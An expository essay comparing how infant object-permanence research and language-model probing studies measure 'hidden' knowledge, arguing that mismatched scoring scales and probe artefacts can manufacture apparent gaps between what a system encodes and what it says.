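To show that one representation could produce the infants' pattern, Munakata and colleagues built a small neural network. Its world contains a ball, which stays still, and a barrier, which moves in front of the ball, hides it for three to seven time steps and moves back. At each step the network receives the positions of whatever is visible and predicts what will be visible next. In outline,

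$$h_t = f(E x_t + R h_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = f(P h_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the activity of the network's 15 internal units, and $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is its prediction of the next input. $E$, $R$ and $P$ are sets of connection strengths, and $f$ keeps the activity within limits.

The model works as follows:

1. While the barrier covers the ball, the input $x_t$ is the same as if there were no ball. Any trace of the ball has to come from the network's own previous activity, through the term $R h_{t-1}$.
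2. The connections start out random, so this trace is useless at first. Whenever the ball reappears and the network has not predicted it, the error changes the connections slightly. Over many repetitions, the internal activity for a hidden ball becomes more like the activity for a visible one.
3. The researchers treat a mismatch between prediction and input as the signal that makes an infant look longer. They measure the network's sensitivity to a hidden ball as the predicted activity of the ball unit when there is a ball behind the barrier, minus the predicted activity when there is none. Sensitivity grows gradually with training and is lower when the ball has been hidden for longer.
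4. A second output, standing for reaching, uses the same internal units. It starts learning later and learns at a tenth of the rate, so its connections are weaker. A visible ball produces strong internal activity, which even weak connections can use. A hidden ball produces fainter activity, which is enough for the prediction output but not for the reaching output.

Partway through training, the network therefore predicts that hidden balls will reappear and "reaches" for visible balls, but hardly reaches for hidden ones. Seven-month-olds show the same combination.

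The researchers then tested which part had to improve for reaching to succeed, using an experiment that can't be done on infants. They froze the reaching connections at an early stage and let the rest of the network keep learning. Reaching for hidden balls still improved about as much as in a normal network. When they froze the internal representation instead, reaching improved less evenly, and long delays still disrupted it.

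The model shows that one representation could be enough for both looking and reaching, but not that infants work this way. Reaching develops late in the network because the researchers gave it a late start and a slow learning rate, so the model does not explain why reaching should need a stronger representation. The "reaching" output also only makes predictions, as the looking output does. Munakata and colleagues say they had no evidence to favour a single representation over separate ones for looking and action.

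Another dispute is over how far the network's knowledge extends. In a version with 35 objects, it could keep track of five that were not in its training, but these shared features with the others. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that such a network may fail with a different kind of event, such as a barrier coming from the other side. Someone who believes that infants have a general principle of object permanence will take this as a sign that the network lacks one. The researchers reply that infants have much richer experience to generalise from, and that nobody has measured how general infants' knowledge is.

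### Searching in the dark

Infants will reach for an object in a dark room at a younger age than they will search for one under a cover. On the means-end account, reaching in the dark is easier because they don't have to remove anything first. On the graded account, an infant looking at a cloth sees a place with no object in it, which may overwhelm a weak representation of the object, whereas in the dark the infant sees nothing that contradicts it.

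The comparison was flawed because most of the toys in the dark made a noise and most of the toys under covers did not. Shinskey and Munakata, in *Are infants in the dark about hidden objects?*, used silent toys and tested the same infants, aged six and a half months, both in the dark and with a cloth. In the dark, the infants reached more often when there was a toy than when there was none, but with the cloth they did not. More than half of the 32 infants never reached in the dark, so the researchers moved the toy closer, added glowing strips to help infants keep their bearings, and found the same pattern in another 16.

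With the cloth, the second group searched significantly *less* often when there was a toy underneath, and the first group showed a similar tendency. The toy could hardly have had this effect if the infants had entirely forgotten it. Shinskey and Munakata suggest that the infants had planned a straight reach, which they could carry out in the dark but the cloth interrupted. That would be a problem with action, though not quite the one Diamond proposed. This explanation does not account for the towel and button results, where the same action worked whether or not the infant could see the toy.

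These experiments confirmed that infants search better in the dark but did not show why. Shinskey and Munakata tested a more distinctive prediction in *Familiarity Breeds Searching*. If experience with a particular object strengthens an infant's representation of it, infants should search more for a familiar object than for a new one. This would be surprising, because infants usually prefer new things.

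The researchers let 24 seven-month-olds reach for the same clay object until they lost interest or had reached for it on 24 trials. They then presented that object and new ones, sometimes in the light and sometimes just before turning the light off. In the light, infants reached for new objects on 88% of trials and for the familiar one on 39%. In the dark, they reached for new objects on 20% and for the familiar one on 32%. Thirteen infants reached more for the familiar object in the dark, three reached more for new ones, and eight showed no difference, mostly because they did not reach at all.

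A means-end deficit cannot explain this reversal, since both kinds of object required the same direct reach. But the infants may have understood that all the objects were still there and remembered the new ones less well. Or keeping a new object in mind may have taken so much effort that little was left for reaching. Shinskey and Munakata acknowledge both possibilities, but object that a general principle explains less and less as its defenders add more reasons why infants fail to act on it.

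I think the disagreement turns on whether remembering a particular hidden toy is part of knowing that it is still there.

An infant may have complete knowledge and a poor memory if memory is a separate requirement. But if memory is part of the knowledge, a weak memory of the toy is weak knowledge of it, which makes the graded account and the memory account hard to tell apart.

### Tracking an object without believing that it persists

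The explanations so far depend on the assumption that infants who look longer at an impossible event represent the hidden object as still existing. In *Object Representation, Identity, and the Paradox of Early Permanence*, Meltzoff and Moore (1998) separate three ideas that this assumption combines. Representing an object means keeping some record of it after it disappears. Identity means that an object seen now is the same one seen before, which young infants first judge by its place and path of movement. Permanence is the further idea that the object continued to exist somewhere while it was out of sight.

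An infant could remember a ball and where it was, compare that memory with what she sees later, and look longer when the two do not match, without having any belief about where the ball was while hidden. This would explain why she does not search, since she has a reason to search only if she believes the ball is behind the screen now.

*Perception of Object Persistence* makes a related proposal, that infants' early success is perceptual. In its model, young infants perceive an object as continuing behind a screen only when several cues combine, and this perception later supports a real concept of permanence.

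Some of the evidence for the identity account comes from search. In *Factors affecting infants' manual search for occluded objects* (2008), infants aged eight and three-quarter months removed a cover from a partly hidden object, but the same infants did not when the cover hid the object completely. They had the skill to uncover the object and used it rather than just grabbing the visible part, which counts against a means-end deficit at that age. The result does not favour identity over a graded representation, however, because a partly visible object would also support a stronger representation.

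The two accounts differ more clearly over what has to develop. On the graded account, infants get better at something they already do, while on the identity account they have to acquire a new idea. *Numerical identity and the development of object permanence* (Meltzoff and Moore, 2009) argues that a good theory should also explain why infants master Piaget's search tasks in a fixed order, which a theory based only on looking times does not address.

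### Novelty and the reliability of looking times

Bogartz and other critics have a simpler explanation for longer looking, that infants respond to how new or familiar a display looks. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, examined this possibility using 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. In each study, infants watched one event repeatedly and then saw an expected event and an unexpected one, both of which looked different from the first in some way. The researchers could therefore calculate two effects from the same infants:

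$$\text{unexpectedness} = L_{\text{unexpected}} - L_{\text{expected}}, \qquad \text{visual novelty} = L_{\text{expected}} - L_{\text{last repetition}},$$

where $L$ is looking time. Unexpectedness added 2.1 seconds on average and visual novelty 1.7. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.29 and 0.24, which are both small.

Infants who lost interest in the repeated event faster had a larger response to visual novelty, but no larger response to unexpectedness. The two effects should have varied together if unexpectedness were just visual novelty. A preference for familiar displays does not explain the results well either. It should have produced a larger unexpectedness effect in studies where the unexpected event was the more familiar of the two, and Kunin and colleagues found no sign of this.

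The analysis may overstate the unexpectedness effect. One test suggested that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the effect from 0.29 to 0.17, though another test found no such bias. Most of the studies were about people and other agents pursuing goals, and the analysis included neither Baillargeon's swinging-screen experiments nor Spelke's 1992 experiments, so it is better evidence for the method than for any particular finding about hidden objects. It also gives no general support to the pattern in Baillargeon's youngest infants, where only those who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event.

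Even if infants look longer because something is unexpected, it is unclear what they expected. Kunin and colleagues' results fit Meltzoff and Moore's account as well as they fit early knowledge of object permanence.

Pupils widen with surprise, but measuring them has given less encouraging results. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded* reports signs that 18-month-olds expected a hidden object, but no such signs in ten-month-olds, in agreement with an earlier pupil study. The older infants' results show that the method can work. But ten-month-olds do search for hidden objects, and in Shinskey's experiment they found balls in milk about as often as in water. So their pupils may not reliably show what they represent, or ten-month-olds may represent hidden objects only when they have a reason to.

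Large replications have made psychologists more cautious about small infant studies. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories tested the claim that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. Of the infants who saw these two characters, 49% chose the helper, which is no better than chance. This result does not count directly against looking-time studies of object permanence, because the infants chose by hand and no object was hidden, but it does show the risk of relying on a famous finding from small samples.

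In *ManyBabies 5*, Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues (2023) set out a plan for many laboratories to test when infants prefer familiar things and when they prefer new ones. According to an influential model, infants prefer a familiar display until they have taken it in, which takes longer if the display is complex, and then prefer something new. Researchers have used this model to explain a wide range of results. Unless they can predict when the switch should happen, both they and their critics can explain longer looking at either event after the fact.

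Spelke (1998) complained that infant researchers sometimes face demands that no empirical research could meet. The complaint is fair when critics keep proposing new perceptual explanations without testing them. But defenders of early knowledge who propose a new performance limit each time infants fail should also have to test their explanations.

### What "masked" would mean

The missing-skill explanation is the only one in which infants have a complete competence that something else hides. If it is right, infants should succeed once they learn the skill or no longer need it. But training seven-month-olds with towels and buttons did not have this effect, and most six-month-olds failed to retrieve a ball from milk even though there was no cover to remove. A memory deficit could still be masking the competence, but only if remembering the toy is not part of that competence.

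On the graded account, the infant has part of the competence. Making the task easier may reveal that part, as testing in the dark seems to do, but the infant's representation of the hidden object also has to become stronger before the infant can search reliably. "Masked" is misleading here because it suggests that the infant's knowledge is complete and that something else keeps the infant from using it.

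If Meltzoff and Moore are right, infants' looking reveals a real ability to keep track of which object is which. On their account, infants do not yet have the idea of permanence, so there is no masked knowledge of it. If infants look longer only because of novelty or familiarity, their looking is not evidence that they know anything about hidden objects.

There is fairly strong evidence that a means-end deficit is not the only cause in infants of six to nine months. It is much less clear whether a weak representation, a poor memory or a grasp of identity without permanence is the better explanation, because each can explain most of the same results.

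## Measuring what a model encodes and what it says on one scale

The explanations of the infants' behaviour all assume a real gap to explain. Diamond questioned this for some experiments, because researchers judged reaching against perfect performance but looking against chance. Similarly, some studies of language models score a probe by one rule and the model's answers by another, and the difference between the rules can look like a difference in knowledge.

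### One signal, three scores

Suppose a system has to tell true statements from false ones using an internal signal that gives each statement a single number. For false statements, the number is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For true statements, it is normally distributed with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The signal therefore contains some information about truth, but many false statements get higher numbers than some true ones.

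A researcher could score this system in several ways. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

1. Ranking: pick a true statement and a false one at random, and check whether the true one has the higher number. The difference between the two numbers has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the true statement wins with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.76$.
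2. Yes or no, with a fair threshold: the system answers "true" whenever the number is above 0.5, halfway between the means. It accepts 69% of true statements and rejects 69% of false ones, since $\Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$.
3. Yes or no, with the threshold 1 unit too high: the system answers "true" only above 1.5. It now accepts 31% of true statements and rejects 93% of false ones. With equal numbers of each, it is right 62% of the time.

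If a researcher scores a probe by ranking and the model's answers by the third method, she will find a gap of 14 percentage points even if both use the same signal. If the threshold were 3 units too high, the answers would be right about 50% of the time, and the gap would be 26 points.

The ranking score is usually called AUC, short for "area under the ROC curve". It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it does not depend on any threshold.

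Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report an extreme case of a misplaced threshold in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, the premises of a logical argument and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in half of the 1,200 trials, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states, however, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964, so the model seemed to contain nearly all of the knowledge needed for the task even though its answers expressed none of it.

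The researchers then looked at the scores the model gave YES and NO before answering. YES always scored higher, but its lead was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Without a probe, the size of this lead distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. On average, the lead was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the model would have switched to NO. When the researchers moved only this threshold, to a value chosen using other arguments, accuracy rose to 81%.

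| Qwen3-0.6B | Ranking (AUC) | Yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Printed answer | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| Lead of YES over NO | 0.887 | 81.0%, with the threshold moved |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.964 | 89.8% |

The normal distributions of the worked example fit these results well. They predict that a signal with an AUC of 0.887 can support a yes/no accuracy of 80%, and that one with an AUC of 0.964 can support 90%. The probe's advantage over the model's own output scores is 8 or 9 points whether both are measured by AUC or both by accuracy. Comparing the probe's AUC with the accuracy of the printed answers would make the advantage appear to be 46 points. In larger models of the same family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage was smaller, at about 0.01 in AUC.

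The bad threshold is a real fault, and someone who sees only the printed answers learns nothing from them. But anyone with access to the model's output probabilities could have found and fixed the fault without looking at the hidden states.

Mismatched scales also appear in published results. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous, to Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's replies flagged 45% of the hazardous cases. A probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 98.2%, and the researchers report the difference as a 53-percentage-point gap between internal knowledge and behaviour.

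The 45% covers only the hazardous cases, while the AUC depends on the harmless ones too, and the model correctly left 84% of those unflagged. If the model's replies come from a normally distributed signal with a threshold, the two rates together imply that the means are

$$\Phi^{-1}(0.451) + \Phi^{-1}(0.844) \approx 0.89$$

standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC between 0.73 and 0.74. The gap is then about 25 points, less than half the published figure.

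Even this may be too large. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patient care. A classifier that detected only a case's source would separate hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.83.

### Ranking the answers to one question

Gekhman and colleagues avoid the threshold problem by defining knowledge as ranking from the start. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers in all their wordings and $B$ a set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function $S$ uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge, according to $S$, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

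$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\right].$$

The full definition of $K$ also averages over different phrasings of the question, but the researchers used only one to save computing time. If every pair is in the right order, they call this perfect knowledge.

An external scoring function may use only the probabilities the model gives to output tokens, while an internal one may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average $K$ than every external function, by more than chance would explain. Both kinds of function are compared using the same candidates, pairs and counting rule. If a model gives inflated scores to all the answers to a question, $K$ does not change.

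$K$ resembles AUC, but AUC usually pools all the questions in a dataset. A score that only separated easy questions from hard ones could then have a high AUC, because answers to easy questions are more often right. It would not raise $K$, which compares answers to the same question.

The researchers could not test every external function, so they chose three. The first is the probability of producing the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The second corrects this for length, since longer answers have smaller products. For the third, P(True), they show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability the model assigns to "correct". Their internal function is a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and answer.

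The question about who makes the Volvo B58 shows how the definition works. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores to two correct answers and four wrong ones:

| Answer | Probability | Length-corrected | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
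| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By plain probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so three of the eight pairs are ranked correctly. Correcting for length reduces this to two, because "BMW Group" moves just above "Volvo". With P(True), five pairs are ranked correctly. "Volvo" scores higher than two wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" higher than three, while its tie with "BMW Group" counts as a miss. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

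However, the probe's success depends on ranking the answers. Its highest score is 0.465, so with the usual threshold of 0.5 it would reject all six, including the two correct ones. With the same threshold, P(True) would accept both correct answers and reject two of the four wrong ones. Each would therefore be right about four of the six answers on a yes/no test, and the probe would have no advantage.

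$K$ also depends on the exact wording of answers. Four of the eight pairs involve "Volvo Buses". When answers are scored by the probability of producing them, a model that knows Volvo makes the bus but always writes "Volvo" could rank all four pairs wrongly. Part of what looks like ignorance on that score may be a preference for one name over another.

### The size of the gap

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which record label represents a musician. The researchers chose these because the answers are specific and hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers checked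 1,080 of its decisions by hand.

They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, showing it one correct and one wrong answer that the model had produced for each. They wanted the probe to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, and not just questions the model can answer from those it can't.

The probe gave a higher $K$ than any of the external scores for every model and every type of question. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best external score, with averages of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These differences are relative, so if the best external $K$ were 0.50, a 40% gap would put the internal $K$ at 0.70. Some of the difference may arise because the probe, unlike the external scores, learned from labelled examples.

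In some cases the model never produced an answer that the probe ranked first. There are two figures for this, with different conditions:

- In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, although that answer did not appear once in the 1,000 samples.
- In 7.2% of questions, the samples contained no correct answer in any wording, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate.

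The Volvo question does not meet the second set of conditions. The model never produced "Volvo Buses", but it did produce "Volvo".

Luck could explain many such cases if each question had only a few wrong candidates. For the questions about marriage, the researchers' counts imply an average of more than 200 different answers per question. A random ranking would rarely put the right one first among so many, though some questions may have only a few candidates.

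Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only modestly. When the models generated the most likely token at each step, they were right 21.2% of the time. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. The probe could often pick out a right answer, but the sampled answers did not always include one.

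### Producing an answer and checking one

P(True) was the best external score in every comparison. It uses only output probabilities, so part of the gap between the probe and the probability of producing an answer disappears when someone asks the model to check an answer. Llama's gap is small because P(True) came much closer to the probe than the other two scores did. A study that compared the probe only with how likely Llama was to produce each answer would have reported far more hidden knowledge.

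Other work confirms that a model's answers can conflict with its own checks of them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes a probe on hidden states recorded before the researchers asked the model to check its answer. Among 1,764 wrong answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.83 with the model's later verdict and at 0.02 with the probability the model had given to the answer. A researcher who used such a probe and treated answer probability as the output would find a striking dissociation, even though asking the model to check its answer would have given her much the same information.

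Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced how this difference arises in training. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them repeatedly during training. The models could confirm a fact before they could supply it. For GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, whose training data is secret, they used real facts that the web covers to varying degrees, such as share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They found the same order, in that the models could do neither task for poorly covered facts, could only confirm better covered ones, and could do both for the best covered.

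Raw percentages for the two tasks are not on one scale either, because a guesser gets half of all yes/no questions right but almost no open ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore compare the models' accuracy at checking answers with chance, and also test whether the models reject wrong answers. The second test matters because when the researchers changed a fact partway through training, the models learned to supply the new answer but still confirmed the old one too. Similarly, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same P(True) of 0.980.

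The right answer can also be among a model's likely outputs without being the most likely. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that when models were confidently wrong about well-known facts, the first token of the right answer was among their five most likely in more than half of cases. For obscure facts, it was outside the top 100 in over a third of cases. A place in the top five is weak evidence of knowledge when only a few answers are sensible, but it is a reason to check the whole output distribution before looking for the answer in the hidden states.

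### Earlier truth probes

Before anyone defined $K$, researchers had looked in models' hidden states for a signal of whether statements are true. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) recovered one without using labelled examples. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to detect false statements from a model's hidden states. These early probes were usually a little more accurate than the models' answers.

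Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, questioned whether "lying" was the right description. They compared a linear probe with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probe was more accurate in all six comparisons, by anything from less than 1 percentage point to more than 20. The researchers then sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

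- Confabulation: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- Deception: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. (The researchers use the word because others had, and do not claim that the models intend anything.)
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

In most disagreements, the probe or the model was uncertain. The probe's confidence matched its accuracy much better than the model's did, which explained much of the probe's advantage. Cases where both were confident but disagreed were common in only one of the three datasets, CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, and the probe also made many errors there.

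The models' answers on CREAK were right only 50 to 51% of the time. Badly placed thresholds can produce such scores, as Qwen3-0.6B's YES answers show, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the models lacked the knowledge. Liu and colleagues themselves suspected that a better prompt would have changed the result on CREAK.

They also took a weighted average of the two sources of answers. On a set of science questions, GPT-J's own answers were right 84.1% of the time, the probe's 88.6%, and the combination 90.5%. So the model's output contained useful information that the probe had missed. That information must also be in the hidden states, since the model computes its output from them, but a linear probe recovers only some of what they contain. Its score can therefore underestimate what the model encodes, though it can also overestimate it.

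### Larger models and models that reason

Gekhman and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because sampling and marking so many answers is resource-intensive. The 2026 studies of larger models use other measures, so they can show whether a gap persists but not whether it is still 40%.

In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) scored a probe, a lens and the model's answers on the same two-way choice for the same 48 sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. A model that picks the nearest name gets the second kind wrong. On one version of the task, Qwen3-14B chose correctly for 96% of sentences of the first kind and 58% of the second. The probe was right for all sentences of the second kind.

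The probe's score is the best over all layers and five ways of combining word positions, which favours the probe. If 20 independent classifiers guessed at random on 48 items, the best would get about 63% right on average. The best probes for Gemma-4 E4B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B scored 60% and 62.5%, so they are little evidence that those models encode anything about these sentences. Qwen3-14B's perfect score is far too high to be explained by this kind of luck. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) also compares the best probe with the model's responses, in models of up to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images of documents. The probe was more accurate for every model and task.

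Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and several studies have probed their hidden states along the way. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) found that after only four tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a maths problem, with an AUC of 0.84. But the model solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a probe that could only tell easy from hard would have an AUC of 0.77. A different model's hidden states may also work as well, since Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that they predict a model's success in maths about as accurately as its own. And even if a probe predicted failure perfectly, that would not show that the model encodes the right answer.

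*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that probes can predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, better than chance before it begins to reason. This is evidence that the model commits to an answer early, but not that it has hidden knowledge, because the probes predict what the model will say, whether or not it is correct.

A probe can also seem to disagree with a model's answer because it tests for something other than what the model was asked. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes detected the altered text with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model versions tested, including one with reasoning switched on. The same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer. The researchers call this knowing without saying, but a model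 can encode that a step looks wrong without encoding the correct result.

Outsiders have no access to the hidden states of the largest models, so they can only compare one kind of output with another. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in at least one of two tasks that include the original text leading up to it, and as known if the model answers all four questions in a set without that text. By these rules, the best models encode 95 to 98% of the facts, but fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answer without reasoning.

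Some of this difference arises because encoding a fact requires success on only one of two tasks, while knowing it requires success on all four of the others. A model that got each task right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts but know only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$, even though all six tasks were equally easy for it. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the effect must be smaller than this, but four successes are still harder to achieve than one.

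Letting the models reason first gives better evidence. Models trained to reason then recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not known, and no more than 20% of those they had not encoded. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on or off. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one right answer, and in some cases nearly doubled it, although most of the questions were simple and needed no working out. When Llama, Mistral and Gemma failed to produce some answers in 1,000 attempts, they were answering without reasoning first. A model that never produces a fact this way might still produce it after some reasoning.

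## Checking that the readout reports something the model has and uses

A probe can outperform a model's own answers on a fair scale without showing that the model has masked competence. The probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples. It may detect something that usually accompanies true statements rather than truth itself. Or it may detect truth in a part of the hidden state that the model never uses.

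### What the probe learns for itself

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, typically about 4,000 in a model with 7 billion parameters, so it can usually fit any set of labels for 4,000 examples perfectly, even random ones. Success on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain the property of interest, and researchers have to test the probe on new examples.

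An example can have new wording but old content. A probe that has seen "Paris is the capital of France" with the label "true" may recognise the fact in "France's capital is Paris" and repeat the label. John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised control tasks in 2019 to measure this kind of memorisation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. The researcher gives each item a random label, keeps the label wherever the item recurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Then

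$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

If a probe is right 90% of the time on the real task and 85% on a control task with random labels, memorisation could explain most of its success. Testing only on facts that were absent from the probe's training guards against memorisation more directly, because a probe trained on random labels can then do no better than guess.

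More complex probes make false successes more likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 result that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even an untrained network seem to carry out an algorithm of the researcher's choice. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe does nearly as well there, the knowledge it seems to find does not come from the model's training.

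Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020 to measure how easily a probe can extract a property, as well as how accurately. In one version of their method, the probe predicts each label after training only on the examples before it. The total cost in bits is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i, \text{earlier examples}),$$

where $h_i$ is a hidden state and $y_i$ its label. If there are equally many true and false statements and the hidden states are useless, each label costs about one bit. If the property is easy to extract, the probe soon predicts well and the total is much lower. A probe that needs thousands of examples to work gets a poor score even if it is accurate in the end.

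Even a simple probe applied to new facts can rely on general patterns learned from the labels. If right answers in the training set tend to be full company names, the probe may learn to prefer full company names. Similarly, in the study by Basu and colleagues, the source of a patient case was a clue to whether it was hazardous. To detect this problem, researchers can train a classifier on the text alone, or on a simple feature of it such as length. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence about the model. Researchers can also use a probe on a different model's hidden states as a baseline, as Ashuach and colleagues did.

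Labels also give probes an advantage over the output scores that researchers compare them with. In the study by Gekhman and colleagues, training on labels determined how the probe weighted the information in the hidden states, though the labels did not include who makes the Volvo B58. A fairer comparison would train a small classifier on the same labels, with only the output scores as input. The classifier might, for instance, give P(True) less weight when the answer is long. If it did at least as well as the probe, there would be no reason to think that the hidden states contained knowledge missing from the output.

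### A readout that fell from 95% to 65%

Errors in testing can produce even larger effects. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, studied Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin tested whether the model's hidden states contain information about which of two replies human raters preferred. In the first version of the paper, a small network given the hidden states chose the preferred reply 95.2% of the time. Kirin later withdrew this figure and others.

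| Readout | First version | Corrected | Main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network comparing two replies | 95.2% | 64.7% | The preferred reply always came first |
| Linear probe on the difference between replies | 84.5% | 61.5% | Training included mirror images of test examples |
| Linear probe on single replies | 21.75% | 54.9% | Training included the other reply from the same pair |

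The small network gave a positive score when it favoured the reply shown first. Let $s(c,r)$ be its score with the preferred reply $c$ first and the rejected reply $r$ second. Scoring both orders separates the effect of content from the effect of order:

$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(c,r) - s(r,c)\right], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(c,r) + s(r,c)\right].$$

The order part averaged +1.26. If the content part of a pair was −0.5, meaning that the network favoured the wrong reply, the total could still be $-0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76$ and count as a success. When Kirin put the preferred reply second, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. He had originally checked for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores moved in opposite directions, which showed that the network responded to content, but this check could not detect a constant bonus for the first reply.

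The linear probes had a different problem, which came from how Kirin split the data. Kirin turned each pair into two examples and divided the examples at random between training and testing, so often one example from a pair was used for training and the other for testing. For the probe on differences, one example was the exact negative of the other, which made the test very easy. For the probe on single replies, the two examples shared a conversation but had opposite labels. A probe that relied on features of the conversation therefore tended to predict the wrong label, which is why it scored far below chance. Kirin had taken this low score as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies.

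One error in the second version lowered the results instead of inflating them. The two conversations in each test pair differed only in their final replies, and cutting long conversations to 384 tokens removed some of those replies. This made the two inputs identical in 615 of 8,000 pairs, and the scoring rule counted all of these ties as wrong.

After the corrections, the linear probe on differences was still right 61.5% of the time, compared with 52.9% for a baseline that used the replies' length and the overall size of the hidden states. The hidden states therefore contain some information about people's preferences, but a linear probe can extract only a little of it.

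### Truth and its correlates

A probe for truth learns from true and false statements, but these differ in other ways too. The true ones may contain words that occur together more often, or resemble things that people often write. A probe that detects such a correlate will work only where the correlate predicts truth.

Negated statements help distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that ignores the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B, using three of its last layers. After training on statements about other subjects, the probes correctly classified about 81 to 83% of scientific statements such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 37 to 41% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their scores on the negated statements were closer to what a probe would get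 by ignoring "not" completely (about 17 to 19%) than to what a good truth probe would get (about 80%).

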